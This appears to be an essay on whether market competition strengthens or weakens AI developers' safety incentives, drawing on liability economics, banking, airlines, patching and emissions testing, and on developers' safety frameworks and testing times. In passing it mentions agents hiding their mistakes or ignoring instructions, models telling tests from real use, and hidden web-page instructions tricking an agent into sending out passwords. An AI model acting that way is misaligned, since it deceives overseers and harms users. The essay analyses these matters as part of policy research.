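Rich companies can also escape their obligations by selling assets to poor ones. Armitage, Boomhower and Hausman, in *Cutting Costs or Cutting Corners*, followed hundreds of thousands of oil and gas wells in four states. According to NBER's *Asset Transfers and End-of-Life Management of Oil and Gas Wells* (2026), idle wells that had changed hands were 5 percentage points less likely to have been sealed five years later, and the gap was widest for those bought by small firms. Some of these sales make sense regardless, because a small firm with low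 running costs can keep an old well producing for longer.

The evidence from other hazardous industries is weaker. Ringleb and Wiggins (1990) studied diseases that appear long after workers are exposed to a dangerous substance, a delay that gives a company years to move its assets out of reach. They compared US industries by how often workers encountered proven or suspected carcinogens, and found that more small firms entered the more hazardous industries between 1967 and 1980. They estimated that the wish to avoid liability had increased the number of small corporations across the economy by roughly 20%, and thought large companies were handing their most dangerous work to small ones.

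But hazardous industries may have attracted small firms for other reasons, and later studies differ on how companies respond to liability. Alberini and Austin's 2002 version of *Accidents Waiting to Happen* links smaller firms to more pollution releases in states with strict liability, but finds that the number of small firms hadn't necessarily grown. In *Growing Out of Trouble?* (2010), Gormley and Matsa studied companies whose workers had been exposed to newly identified carcinogens and found that those with weak finances tended to grow by buying large businesses in unrelated industries.

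Oil shipping provides examples of both responses. After the Exxon Valdez spill of 1989, Congress and many states greatly increased liability for spills, and people in the industry predicted that responsible shippers would leave American waters to poor ones. *The Judgment Proof Opportunity* (van 't Veld, Rausser and Simon, 1997) reports that companies with a single ship owned 29.6% of the tankers trading in the US in 1980 and 45.5% in 1991, though much of that rise may have come before the new laws. Yet *Liability and Organizational Choice* (Brooks, 2002) found that the major oil companies began to carry more of their own oil. A court might make an oil company pay for a contractor's spill, and a contractor with few assets is more likely to spill oil. In Brooks's example, hiring such a contractor pays only if the oil company has less than a 70% chance of having to cover the damages the contractor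 can't pay. If the damage from a spill doubles, that limit falls to 57%.

Liability can favour either small or large firms. In the model by van 't Veld and colleagues, it favours small firms if safety costs the same per unit of output at every size, and only the smallest firms survive. It favours large firms if they can prevent accidents much more cheaply, so that a firm twice as large, spending the same amount per unit, has no more accidents in total. AI may be close to this second case for faults in the AI model itself, since testing for dangerous abilities is mostly a fixed cost. AI is further from this case for misuse, which probably grows with the number of users.

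### Future profits as a reason for caution

A company that fails loses its future profits as well as its present assets. Economists who study banks call the value of those future profits franchise value. Michael Keeley argued in *Deposit Insurance, Risk, and Market Power in Banking* (1990) that competition had eroded the franchise value of US banks. For decades, regulation had protected them from rivals, which made a banking licence too valuable to risk losing. As that protection weakened, banks had less reason to be cautious. Keeley found that large banks with more market power, which he measured by comparing their market value with the book value of their assets, held more capital against losses. They also paid less interest on large uninsured deposits, which suggests that depositors thought they were safer.

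Thomas Hellmann, Kevin Murdock and Joseph Stiglitz (2000) turned the argument into a model in which a bank can invest prudently or gamble. In simplified form, it stays prudent if

extra profit from gambling < added chance of failure × franchise value

Competition for deposits forces banks to offer higher interest, which reduces their future profits and so the right-hand side.

The earlier Cournot example shows how quickly entry could do the same to AI developers. Suppose each developer has a fixed cost of $1 billion a year, investors discount future profits at 10% a year, and releasing a model without testing it adds a 5% chance of ruin.

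| Developers | Profit per developer, per year | Franchise value | Expected loss from a 5% chance of ruin |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | $3 billion | $30 billion | $1.5 billion |
| 4 | $1.56 billion | $15.6 billion | $0.78 billion |
| 5 | $0.78 billion | $7.8 billion | $0.39 billion |
| 7 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

If skipping the tests brings in an extra $0.5 billion, developers test when there are three or four of them but not when there are five. The gain from skipping tests may also shrink as the market gets more crowded. If it is a fifth of each developer's annual earnings before fixed costs, they stop testing only when there are six of them. With seven, they have no future profits to protect, so any gain is enough to make them skip the tests.

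Higher profits can make firms more cautious, but customers pay for those profits through higher prices. Van 't Veld and colleagues found that market power never fully solves the judgment-proof problem, because in their model a firm with market power either takes too little care or charges too much.

### The dispute among banking economists

John Boyd and Gianni De Nicoló replied in 2005 that Keeley's argument leaves out the borrowers. A bank with few rivals charges more for loans. A business that pays more interest keeps less of its profit, so it has less to lose and takes bigger risks. More competition therefore lowers loan rates, which makes borrowers and banks safer.

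Something similar could happen to companies that build products on AI models. If a developer with few rivals takes most of the profit from an AI medical assistant, the company selling the assistant has little to lose by launching it too early. Cheaper models would give that company a business worth protecting, but would also make the developer's business less valuable.

David Martinez-Miera and Rafael Repullo (2010) showed that both sides could be right. Boyd and De Nicoló's model assumes that a bank's loans all succeed or fail together, so interest on good loans never helps cover losses on bad ones. In reality, defaults are only partly correlated, so higher interest rates make more borrowers fail but also bring in more money from those who repay. As a result, adding banks to a market can first lower the risk that a bank fails and then raise it.

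For example, suppose a bank loses half of the money on each failed loan. The interest margins and failure rates below are invented.

| Competition | Bank's margin on a good loan | Average share of loans that fail | Share that would bankrupt the bank |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weak | 30% | 30% | 37.5% |
| Moderate | 10% | 5% | 16.7% |
| Intense | 2% | 2% | 3.8% |

The bank facing moderate competition can survive more than three times its usual number of failures, while the other two would be in trouble after a year somewhat worse than average.

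Later evidence on US banks mostly supports Keeley. In *Does Competition Affect Bank Risk?* (2017), Liangliang Jiang, Ross Levine and Chen Lin used the fact that states opened their markets to out-of-state banks at different times, and that banks from nearby states were the most likely to enter. They found that stronger competition reduced banks' profits and franchise values and made the banks riskier.

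Shareholders' personal liability also affects risk-taking. Before the 1930s, the owners of many American banks had to contribute extra money if their bank failed. Mitchener and Richardson (2013), in *Does "Skin in the Game" Reduce Risk Taking?*, compared states that kept this rule with states that dropped it, and found that banks borrowed less relative to their capital where the rule remained.

Banks are an imperfect guide to AI developers. Governments insure most people's deposits, so depositors have little reason to leave a bank that takes large risks. Investors in an AI start-up have no such insurance, so they will object to risks that could ruin the company, but not necessarily to risks to people outside it.

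### Airline profits and accidents

Airlines are a closer comparison in one respect, because their accidents can kill people. In *Profitability and Product Quality* (1990), Nancy Rose studied 35 large US airlines between 1957 and 1986. Less profitable airlines tended to have more accidents and other safety incidents, and the link was strongest among the smaller ones. An airline that is short of money might put off maintenance or hire less experienced pilots. But weak management could cause both low profits and accidents. Fatal crashes are also so rare that it is hard to judge how careful an airline is from its record.

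The airline accident rate kept falling after 1978, when Congress let airlines set their own fares and routes, even though competition increased and several airlines went bankrupt. The government kept its safety rules, and aircraft were improving. This suggests that thin profits are not the main influence on safety. An industry can become more competitive and safer at the same time, at least when the government enforces safety rules.

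### What AI developers have to lose

Franchise value depends on future profits, and investors expect those of leading AI developers to be huge, even though loss-making developers such as OpenAI and xAI look like reckless banks when judged by current profits. At a valuation of $1.4 trillion, a 1% chance of ruin would cost Anthropic's shareholders $14 billion on average. A leading developer therefore has a strong reason to avoid a scandal that could destroy it, even if it has never made a profit.

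A fringe developer worth $2 billion would lose only $20 million on average from the same 1% chance of being wiped out. It may also gain less from rushing a release. If an early release would raise either company's value by 2%, both should take the gamble, whatever their size. Fringe developers are the greater danger when they have a chance at a very large prize or are about to fail anyway. A developer with six months of cash left and no new investors in sight loses almost nothing if a rushed release goes wrong. The fall in AI shares in autumn 2026 could put more developers in that position.

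Franchise value may encourage caution, but it doesn't compensate victims. A developer's valuation would collapse after a disaster, just when the company needed to raise money against it. Victims may also be unable to collect from its other assets, because a developer that rents its computing power owns few chips for a court to seize, and lenders have first claim on chips that secure a loan.

Leading developers can pay for harms of moderate size. In September 2025, days after announcing that it had raised $13 billion, Anthropic agreed to pay $1.5 billion to authors whose books it had downloaded from pirate libraries. The $1.5 billion equals at least five years of Moonshot's revenue at its 2026 level. Google can draw on its parent company, Alphabet, which earned more than $100 billion in profit in 2025. But a rich parent company doesn't always ensure that victims are compensated, because US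 courts rarely make a parent pay for harm that its subsidiary caused.

Even a company that is rich at home can be judgment-proof towards foreign victims. An American hospital that won a case against a Chinese developer, for example, would struggle to collect the money unless the developer had assets in the US. An anonymous programmer who removes the safeguards from an open-weight model and publishes the result is even harder to sue.

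Insurance covers little of this gap. The Financial Times reported in October 2025 that OpenAI was insured for up to $300 million against new kinds of AI risk, though one of the newspaper's sources said the figure was much lower. Insurers were reluctant to cover claims that could reach billions of dollars, and OpenAI and Anthropic were considering setting aside investors' money to pay such claims. The next month, the newspaper reported that several large insurers had asked US regulators for permission to exclude AI from ordinary business policies.

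Insurers' reluctance is understandable. They can estimate how often taxis crash, but they have no comparable record of AI disasters, and one flaw in a popular model could produce thousands of claims at once. More insurance wouldn't necessarily make developers more careful, either. Shavell found that insurance can weaken the incentive to take care if the insurer can't observe how careful its customer is.

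### Harms too large for any company

Accident victims can be better off when the company responsible is rich enough to pay for the damage. BP's 2010 oil spill in the Gulf of Mexico cost tens of billions of dollars, which BP could pay. Viscusi and Zeckhauser (2011) point out that if a medium-sized or even a large firm had caused the spill, much of the damage would have gone unrepaired and many of the losses would have been at best partly compensated.

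But even the largest AI developer would be judgment-proof after a big enough disaster. Suppose criminals could use a model to start a pandemic that did $10 trillion of damage, and a $3 billion precaution would cut the chance of this from 0.2% to 0.1%. The precaution would reduce expected harm by $10 billion. But a developer with $1.4 trillion to lose would reduce its own expected losses by only $1.4 billion, so it would not pay for the precaution. If two developers of that size merged, the reduction would be $2.8 billion, which is still too little to justify paying. For harms on this scale, a developer's size matters much less than it does for an oil spill.

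A very large developer may also expect the government to rescue it. In November 2025 OpenAI's finance chief, Sarah Friar, suggested that the government could guarantee some of the borrowing that pays for AI chips. She soon withdrew the remark, and chief executive Sam Altman said OpenAI didn't want government guarantees for its data centres.

A government rescue can protect a company's lenders without sparing its shareholders. When the US government saved the insurer AIG in 2008, it took almost 80% of the company, so the shareholders lost most of their money, but the lenders were repaid. If lenders to an AI developer expect the same treatment, they have less reason to charge a reckless company higher interest or to ask how it tests its models.

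Rescues are also more likely when a market has few developers. A government whose tax office and hospitals all ran on one company's models could hardly let that company close. If eight developers offered similar models, the government could let one fail and move the work to another.

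## When customers reward safety and when they do not

The risk of losing customers can motivate a developer to improve safety even if it has too few assets to worry about lawsuits. Suppose a company uses a coding agent that destroys some of its files four times a year, and each accident costs the company $500,000. A rival's agent does this only once a year. Switching would reduce these losses by $1.5 million a year, so the first developer has to fix its agent, cut its price by that much or lose the customer. A monopolist could also earn more by selling a safer agent at a higher price, but it would probably keep the customer even if it didn't improve the agent.

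Competition rewards safety only if buyers bear the harm and can see it. Suppose the safer agent costs $1 million a year more to supply but saves the company that buys it $1.5 million a year in accident losses, which makes it the better buy. If the company traces only one accident in three to the agent, it will value the extra safety at $500,000 and choose the more dangerous product. If the accidents hurt strangers instead, the company has no financial reason to pay more for the safer agent, even if it sees the damage clearly.

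### Who invests when several firms use one model

*Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment* (Tsoy, 2026) studies a provider whose model several competing firms build into their products. In one example, the firms are travel agencies with a chatbot that might give customers bad legal advice about cancelling a booking. In a similar real case, a Canadian tribunal ordered Air Canada in 2024 to compensate a passenger after the airline's chatbot gave him wrong information about a refund.

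The provider and the firms make their decisions in this order:

1. The provider chooses how much safety training to give its model.
2. Each firm negotiates a fee with the provider.
3. Each firm chooses how much more safety training to do with its own data.
4. The firms choose how much to sell, as in Cournot's model.

The firms pay for accidents, through fines or a damaged reputation, and the provider doesn't. In a simple version of the model, each sale costs a firm

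a + b/(k + √n)

where k is the firm's own safety data, n is the provider's, a is the cost with a perfectly trained model and b measures how expensive accidents are. The square root means that 100 examples from the provider help a firm only as much as 10 of its own, because the firm's data fit its work better. But the provider's examples help every firm at once.

A firm with fewer accidents has lower costs, so it can sell more, partly by taking customers from rivals. Suppose a travel agency spends $2 million on safety training, which raises its profit by $3 million before subtracting that cost, and $2 million of the increase comes at other agencies' expense. The agency buys the training even though the industry as a whole gains only $1 million from it, which is less than the training costs. Competition therefore leads firms to invest more in safety than would maximise the industry's profit.

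The table shows the amount of safety data behind each product, with the amount in a two-firm market set at 100. It assumes that the firms' products are moderately similar (0.5 on Tsoy's scale from 0 to 1) and that the provider does little safety training itself.

| Competing firms | Safety data behind each product | Amount that would maximise the industry's profit |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 100 | 87 |
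| 5 | 83 | 54 |
| 10 | 67 | 33 |

With ten firms, each invests twice as much in safety as would be best for the industry. But each invests a third less than it would with one rival, because it has fewer sales, so making each one safer saves it less money. More competition widens the gap between the two columns and makes every product less safe.

Investment above the level that maximises the industry's profit may still be too low for everyone else. Tsoy also calculates the investment that would maximise profits and consumers' gains together, and in this example firms exceed that level only when there are at least eight of them. This calculation leaves out harm to consumers that the firms don't pay for. In an extension that includes this harm, more investment is usually justified when safety training can prevent most of it.

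The provider pays for safety training before it negotiates with the firms, and then gets only part of what the training is worth to them. If it gets half, and the firms also do some training of their own, it collects about a quarter of the data that would maximise the industry's profit. The shortfall is larger when the provider charges by the token, as most developers do, than when it charges a flat subscription, because charging by the token raises the cost of each sale and the firms sell less. With five firms, the provider would collect only 18% of the profit-maximising amount.

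The firms would gain by jointly paying the provider to invest more in safety, but each negotiates alone. However, if the provider does so much safety training that the firms do none, fierce competition among them can push its investment above the level that is best for the industry. Each firm then pays a high fee to avoid being the only one without the model.

The competition in this model is among companies that use AI, so it can't show whether having more developers makes AI safer. Tsoy sketches a market with several providers and suggests that competition among them would lower fees without changing safety investment, provided that switching is costly enough to keep them all in business. Firms that use an open-weight model would generally have less safety training behind their products, because they could add only their own to what the model came with. The economic model covers frequent,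 fairly small errors that more training data can steadily reduce, such as offensive replies and unqualified advice, but it leaves out catastrophic risks.

### How quickly software companies fix security holes

Software companies offer better evidence on rivalry among suppliers. When someone finds a security hole in a company's product, its customers are exposed until the company patches it. *Competitive and Strategic Effects in the Timing of Patch Release* (Arora, Forman and colleagues, 2005) measured how long companies took to patch a hole that other companies' products shared.

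An earlier version of *Competition and patching of security vulnerabilities* (Arora, Forman and colleagues, 2010) separated two reasons companies hurry to release patches. The first is that customers can compare how quickly rival companies fix the same problem and leave the slow ones. This competition effect brought patches forward by 52 days on average. The second is that a patch reveals the hole to attackers, so once one company releases its patch, the others' customers are in more danger. This threat brought patches forward by about 24 days, and it applies even when the companies don't sell competing products. The 2010 journal version also found both effects.

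Larger companies also released patches faster, by about 2.5 days for every 10% more sales of a product. If that relationship holds for bigger differences, a company with half the sales would take about 18 days longer. Splitting a software company in two would add a rival, but it could lose some of the benefit of the added competition because each half would have fewer customers over whom to spread the cost of a patch.

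Web browsers show the opposite pattern. In *The effect of competition intensity on software security*, Arrah-Marie Jo (2017) studied 586 security holes that browser companies patched between 2007 and 2016. Jo found that companies released patches faster when the market was more concentrated, but that a very dominant company was slower. Jo (2024) found the same in *The Impact of Competition Intensity on Software Security*, using data from 2009 to 2018.

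Browsers are free, so their makers compete for users mainly on quality and earn money from advertising. In Jo's model, the number of users is fixed, and each company's share of them is proportional to how secure its browser is relative to the others. A monopolist spends nothing on security because it already has every user. If two competing companies each reach a security level of 100, five would each reach only 80 and ten only 60, because a smaller company has less to gain from an improvement. Loyal users also weaken the incentive. If half of all users would never switch, every company's security level is 29% lower.

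The two sets of results can be reconciled. Arora and colleagues compared companies whose products had the same vulnerability, so customers could easily see which were slow to fix it. Jo compared more and less concentrated periods in a single market, where an increase from a few rivals to many left each company with less revenue at stake. Both results are consistent with a large benefit from having some competition and a smaller benefit, or even a loss, from adding more.

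Even a quick patch comes after the product is in use. In *Sell First Fix Later* (Arora, Caulkins and Telang, 2003), the company that offers customers more value releases its product earlier and with more bugs, then spends more on patches. An AI developer could similarly please its customers by releasing a faulty model early and fixing it fast. That is a reasonable trade-off for a customer whose chatbot gives wrong refund advice for a week, but an open-weight developer can't patch the copies others have downloaded.

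### Customers who want the wrong result

In New York State, private garages test whether cars pollute too much. A driver whose car fails has to pay for repairs, while the pollution from a car that wrongly passes harms mostly other people. *Customer-Driven Misconduct* (Bennett, Pierce and colleagues, 2013) analysed 28 million tests at 11,423 testing stations from 2007 to 2010. The state fixed the price of a test, so stations couldn't attract drivers by charging less. Drivers whose cars failed were 11% less likely to return to the same station the next year.

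About 93% of cars passed. Each additional station within 0.2 miles raised the chance of passing by 0.07 percentage points, or 0.09 after accounting for the car's model, age and mileage and for the neighbourhood. With each additional rival, stations passed roughly one more of every hundred cars that should have failed. The first rival had about three times the average effect, and pass rates kept rising until about the sixth.

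Bennett and colleagues looked for signs of cheating, since stations in busy areas might have been better at repairs. A mechanic can erase a car's fault codes just before the test, but the car's computer then shows that some of its self-checks are incomplete. The rules allowed two incomplete checks for cars from 1996 to 2000 and only one for newer cars, so this trick was harder to use on the newer cars. An extra rival raised the pass rate of the older cars by 0.25 percentage points and had almost no effect on the newer ones. Stations that tested only their owners' vehicles, such as those of a city government, were not more lenient when they had nearby rivals.

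This is strong evidence that competition can make a firm serve its customers at other people's expense, but each additional rival had only a small effect. Earlier studies of older testing methods estimated that stations wrongly passed between 20% and 50% of the cars that should have failed, so much of the cheating probably doesn't depend on having one more competitor nearby. For newer cars, a modest change in the test removed nearly all of the effect of competition without closing any stations, which is encouraging.

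Carmakers have had the same conflict between customers and the public. According to Kellogg Insight's *What Volkswagen's Emissions Scandal Can Teach Us about Why Companies Cheat*, researchers who compared emissions on the road with the legal standards found more cheating where competition was fiercer. But if customers don't value cleaner exhaust, companies can also neglect it when they cooperate. In 2021 the European Commission fined Volkswagen and BMW €875 million for agreeing with Daimler not to compete on cleaning diesel exhaust better than the law required.

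Some AI customers want what a safety measure prevents. A security company that tests its clients' networks has good reasons to ask a model how to break into them. If a developer's filter against hacking wrongly blocks 2% of the company's requests, the company has a reason to switch to a developer with a weaker filter, and criminals have an even stronger reason. But the stricter filter protects hospitals and banks that the company has never dealt with.

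### Less scrutiny for small developers

New testing stations responded to nearby rivals about four times as strongly as established stations did. But new stations with no rivals nearby were stricter than established ones by almost a percentage point. By these estimates, a new station was more lenient than an established one only if it had at least five rivals within 0.2 miles. The average number of rivals within that distance was 1.6.

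*Safety vs. Performance* (Jagadeesan, Jordan and Steinhardt, 2024) argues that new AI developers have an advantage because they can be less careful. A large developer attracts journalists and regulators, and its many users are more likely to discover its model's mistakes. Suppose two developers' models each give a dangerous answer once in a million conversations. If the larger developer's model has a billion conversations a day, it gives 1,000 such answers daily, while a smaller developer's model with 100,000 conversations a day gives one every ten days, and perhaps nobody reports it.

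In one model, an established developer and a newcomer each decide what share of their training data should teach useful answers and what share should teach safe ones. The two goals partly conflict, so safety training makes an AI less useful. To protect their reputations, both developers must keep unsafe behaviour below a limit, but the newcomer's limit is looser, so it can use a larger share of its data to teach useful answers. The model is used to work out how much data the newcomer needs to match the established developer's performance.

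If the established developer has little data, the newcomer needs about as much. Beyond a certain point, the newcomer's requirement grows more slowly than the established developer's data. With a value that other researchers estimated for language models, a 16-fold increase in the established developer's data raises the newcomer's requirement only 8-fold. The requirement eventually stops growing, so a newcomer with a finite amount of data could compete with a developer that had an infinite amount.

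The newcomer's advantage depends on the difference between the two safety limits. When the established developer has unlimited data, halving the performance gain from the looser limit means the newcomer needs about 8 to 15 times as much data, or more if the gain is already very small. Equal scrutiny would therefore make entry harder. Jagadeesan and colleagues warn that unequal scrutiny lets newcomers enter but reduces safety, which they call a race to the bottom.

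They assume, without measuring it, that newcomers face less scrutiny. Their reasons are plausible, since some rules apply only to models trained with a lot of computing power. But a famous name can reassure customers. As the earlier spending data showed, many businesses pay more for well-known closed models than for open-weight ones with better scores. A newcomer selling to a bank may have to prove more about its safety than OpenAI does, while one offering a free chatbot to the public may not have to prove anything.

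Lighter scrutiny of small developers makes sense for harms that grow with the number of users, because a small developer causes fewer of them. It makes much less sense for a model that could help someone build a weapon, since a single user is enough to cause the harm.

### Harm to the buyer and harm to others

Whether competition among developers improves safety therefore depends largely on who suffers when a model fails. Nobody has measured the effect for each kind of AI harm, so the last column of this table is a judgement.

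| Harm | Who bears most of it | Can the buyer see it? | Likely effect of more competition |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unreliable work | The buyer | Usually, after some use | Safer |
| Leaks of the buyer's own data | The buyer | Often only after a leak | Safer where buyers can check |
| Misuse of other people's data | Those people | Rarely | Little improvement, or less safe |
| Break-ins with a model's help | The victims | Rarely | Less safe |
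| Loss of control over AI systems | Everyone | Only the early signs | Fewer small failures, but possibly more large ones |

The known demands of business customers mostly concern harms to themselves. In May 2023 Samsung banned its staff from using ChatGPT and similar tools after engineers pasted confidential code into ChatGPT. That August OpenAI launched a version for businesses and promised not to train its models on their data. Between September and December 2023, Microsoft, Google, OpenAI and Anthropic each promised to defend business customers against copyright claims over their AI products' output. Rivals matched one another quickly, as one would expect when buyers care about a risk and can check whether the contract protects them from it.

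The copyright promises also show how the law can make buyers care about harm to other people. Copying hurts authors, who are usually strangers to the buyer, but buyers began to care about it because authors might sue them.

Large customers may care less about behaviour that doesn't affect them. In July 2025 xAI's chatbot Grok praised Hitler in public posts. Less than a week later, the US Department of Defense announced a contract with xAI worth up to $200 million. Officials had presumably chosen the company before the posts appeared, but they didn't withdraw the offer afterwards. These are only a few cases, and they don't show how much customers would pay for a safer model.

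Competition most clearly encourages reliability. A law firm soon notices if its AI assistant invents court cases, and it can try another developer's model the same day. Privacy is harder for customers to reward because they can compare developers' written promises but can't easily check whether developers keep them. Developers' published safety records could help if customers read them and could trust them.

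Customers have reason to reward protection against some kinds of cyber misuse but not others. A customer suffers directly if an attacker hides instructions in a web page and tricks its AI agent into sending out passwords, so developers can win sales by preventing such attacks. If a criminal uses the same agent to attack a hospital, the developer's other customers lose nothing. Competition could therefore produce agents that are hard to trick but will still help a criminal carry out an attack.

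Loss of control may start with failures that customers notice, such as an agent ignoring an instruction or hiding a mistake. Customers will complain, and a developer with rivals will respond. But the developer might just train the agent to stop the behavior customers notice, without finding out what caused it. That would remove the warning signs while leaving the underlying problem in place.

Individual customers have little influence over the risk of the largest disasters, even if they know about it. Suppose a new model has a one-in-1,000 chance of causing a disaster that would cost each of a million business customers $10 million. Each customer's expected loss is $10,000. If all of them switched to a safer developer, at a cost of $5,000 each, and the first developer withdrew the model, they would all be better off. But a customer that switches alone pays the $5,000 and faces almost exactly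 the same risk as before.

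## What AI developers have done under competitive pressure

Customers and courts give developers little reason to prevent the largest disasters, so a lot depends on what developers promise to do themselves. Since 2023 the leading developers have published safety frameworks, which list the dangerous abilities they test for and the protections they will have in place before they train or release a model with those abilities. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* counts 12 companies that published or updated a framework in 2025 (Bengio, Clare et al., 2026). Such a promise puts a developer at the greatest disadvantage when a close rival hasn't made one, and several developers have planned for that situation.

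### Promises that depend on rivals

In the first version of its Responsible Scaling Policy, Anthropic (2023) committed to pause training or delay releases whenever its models' abilities outpaced its safety measures. If other companies' models posed a catastrophic risk, Anthropic wrote, that "does not mean it is acceptable for ours to". The company could imagine loosening the rules only in an extreme emergency, such as a rogue state developing AI so recklessly that a global catastrophe was imminent.

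By May 2025, Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (version 2.2) allowed for weaker safeguards if another developer passed a danger threshold without equivalent protections. In a footnote, the company reasoned that its own model would then add little to the total risk, so "we might decide to lower the Required Safeguards". If it did so, it promised to acknowledge the overall danger and press the US government to regulate.

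OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) has a similar clause with tighter conditions. Before lowering its safeguards, OpenAI must "rigorously confirm" that a rival has released a dangerous system without comparable safeguards. It must also judge that the change wouldn't meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm, announce the change, and stay "more protective than the other AI developer".

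The last condition keeps developers from repeatedly lowering their standards in response to one another. If every developer followed it, none could have lower standards than the first developer to relax its own. That minimum could still be very low, because the least careful developer sets it. Anthropic's footnote had no such minimum.

How much risk another weakly protected model adds depends on whether the same attackers can beat each developer's safeguards. Suppose a careless developer's safeguards stop 50% of attackers, while those of two careful developers stop 95% each. If attackers try all three models and the results are independent, 55% get through at least one. If both careful developers cut their safeguards to 51%, 87% do. But if anyone who can beat the careful developers' safeguards can also beat the careless one's, 50% get through both before and after the cut. OpenAI's condition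 about overall risk could therefore block almost any cut or hardly any, depending on this overlap between attackers, which is hard to measure.

Other developers have taken a similar position. Google DeepMind (2025) wrote in version 2.0 of its framework that its adoption of the measures might depend on whether other developers adopted similar ones. Meta's February 2025 framework reserved the highest risk level for models that would "uniquely enable" a catastrophic attack, so a model that only matched a dangerous one already on the market might not qualify.

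### Anthropic's 2026 rewrite

In February 2026 Anthropic dropped its general promise to pause. The current version of its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), from July, separates what the company plans to do regardless of its rivals from what it thinks the whole industry should do. Anthropic writes of the industry-wide measures that it "cannot commit to following them unilaterally". It argues that if it paused alone, the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace, and careful ones would lose their ability to do safety research.

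An appendix sets out how the company's promises now depend on its competitors:

| Situation | What Anthropic promises |
|---|---|
| It is clearly ahead | To delay until it can make a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained, or until it no longer has a significant lead |
| All competitors with similar models can make that argument | To delay until its own protections are at least as good as theirs |
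| A competitor has a better protection that Anthropic could copy at similar cost | To make a significant effort to match it, but not necessarily to delay |
| A close competitor has weak protections | No promise to delay, though it would "strongly consider" a pause |

The first two promises apply to models that could replace Anthropic's entire research staff at a comparable cost, or that dramatically speed up AI progress.

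People who model AI races worry most about a close race against a careless rival, and Anthropic has not committed to pausing in that case. It argues that pausing alone could leave the world less safe, which is debatable because one developer's caution still lowered the risk in Gan's model. But Anthropic also worries that a developer that falls behind can no longer do useful safety research, and that loss could outweigh the benefit of caution.

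It's hard to say how much of the change was due to competition. According to Semafor, an Anthropic executive told TIME that it made no sense to "make unilateral commitments" if competitors were "blazing ahead". Anthropic (2026) gave more weight to other problems. Its tests couldn't clearly establish whether a model had crossed a danger threshold, so they did little to persuade governments or rivals. US politics had turned towards competitiveness and growth. The strictest protections might also be impossible for any company alone. The research organisation RAND considers security against the most capable state hackers "currently not possible". A developer with no competitors would still face the testing and security problems.

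Anthropic also says the situation it fears, in which it pauses while careless rivals continue, hasn't happened yet. The rewrite is therefore evidence of how a company responds to competition it expects.

Rivalry had earlier helped to spread safety frameworks. Anthropic points out that OpenAI and Google DeepMind adopted broadly similar frameworks within months of its first version. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* lists 12 developers with published policies, including small ones such as Magic and Cohere. Developers can easily copy a framework, but following it is harder when that means giving up a launch.

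### Less time for tests

Most of the public evidence on testing time is about OpenAI. The company said in 2023 that it had spent more than six months making GPT-4 safer after training it. In April 2025 the Financial Times reported that OpenAI now gave staff and outside testers only days to examine some models, and that people familiar with the process blamed competitive pressure. Some testers had less than a week with the o3 model. One person who had tested GPT-4 told the newspaper that some of its dangerous abilities were discovered only after two months. METR, which tested o3 before its release, also said it had done so in a relatively short time.

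OpenAI replied that automated tests had made its process more efficient. The Decoder noted that the company's updated framework came out shortly after these reports. OpenAI says in the framework that new reasoning techniques let it improve models with less training, so it releases them more often and needs tests that can keep up. Every model the framework covers goes through automated tests. Slower studies, such as laboratory work with human experts, follow if OpenAI's internal safety group asks for them.

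Testing time could have shrunk even without competition, because a small improvement to a familiar model needs less testing than a large one, and software can run tests in hours that used to take people weeks. But automated tests can miss problems an expert would find. Bengio and colleagues report that models now more often distinguish tests from real use, which makes even a testing period of the same length less informative.

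Releases have become more frequent. OpenAI launched GPT-4 in March 2023 and its successor, GPT-4 Turbo, almost eight months later. It launched GPT-5, GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2 between August and December 2025. Anthropic released Claude Opus 4.1, Sonnet 4.5, Opus 4.5 and Opus 4.6 roughly two months apart between August 2025 and February 2026.

Some tests take longer than the gap between model releases. Anthropic supported a long laboratory trial of whether AI helps people with biological work, and found that more powerful models were available by the time such studies finished. In 2024 Anthropic also extended the maximum interval between its full assessments from three months to six, explaining that the shorter interval had made teams favour frequent tests over thorough ones. The longer interval may well have improved the tests, but it also meant that a model could change for longer before anyone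 repeated them.

### Models released before their safety reports

Leading developers usually publish a safety report, often called a system card or model card, when they release a major model. In 2025 several well-known models arrived without one:

| Model | Developer | Release | Safety report |
|---|---|---|---|
| R1 | DeepSeek | January | September |
| Deep Research | OpenAI | Start of February | End of February |
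| Gemini 2.5 Pro | Google | End of March | Mid-April |
| GPT-4.1 | OpenAI | April | None |
| Grok 4 | xAI | July | August |

OpenAI said that GPT-4.1 didn't need a separate report because it wasn't a frontier model. Google told TechCrunch that the first version of Gemini 2.5 Pro was experimental and that it had already tested the model for safety. Google also said it was launching models more often to keep up with the industry. It thus acknowledged that rivals influenced its pace, but it didn't say it had skipped any tests.

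When a company publishes its report late, people use the model before outside researchers can check the company's reasoning, though the company may have tested the model on time. The list is also a poor basis for comparing large and small developers, because fringe developers attract less scrutiny.

### How outside experts rate developers

The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026) allows a more systematic comparison. The institute, a nonprofit that campaigns for limits on advanced AI, collected evidence on nine companies up to June 3, 2026. It used public documents, news reports and a survey to cover 37 indicators in six areas. Seven independent experts then gave grades from A+ (4.3 points) to F (0) in the areas they knew best, deciding for themselves how much weight each indicator deserved. A company's overall score is the average of its scores in the six areas, three of which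 appear here:

| Company | Overall score | Risk assessment | Current harms | Safety frameworks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 2.66 | C+ | B- | B- |
| OpenAI | 2.28 | C+ | C | C+ |
| Google DeepMind | 2.01 | C+ | C | C |
| Meta | 1.32 | D+ | D- | C- |
| Z.ai | 0.88 | F | C- | D- |
| Alibaba Cloud | 0.87 | F | C- | D- |
| xAI | 0.65 | D- | F | D |
| DeepSeek | 0.47 | F | D- | F |
| Mistral | 0.33 | F | F | F |

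The top three developers average 2.3 and the other six average 0.75. Company size explains little of this pattern. Alibaba is much richer than Z.ai but has almost the same score, and Anthropic outscores Google DeepMind, whose parent company is much larger. The gap is therefore weaker support than it first seems for the fear that trailing developers are less careful.

The gap also depends on what the experts graded. "Current harms" covers benchmark tests of the models, along with privacy, military use and companies' responses to incidents. Z.ai and Alibaba score close to OpenAI and Google DeepMind in this category and above Meta. Both do much worse on risk assessment and written frameworks, and neither has published a full framework. Their models may be safer than their overall scores suggest, although benchmarks would miss a rare and dangerous ability that nobody had tested for.

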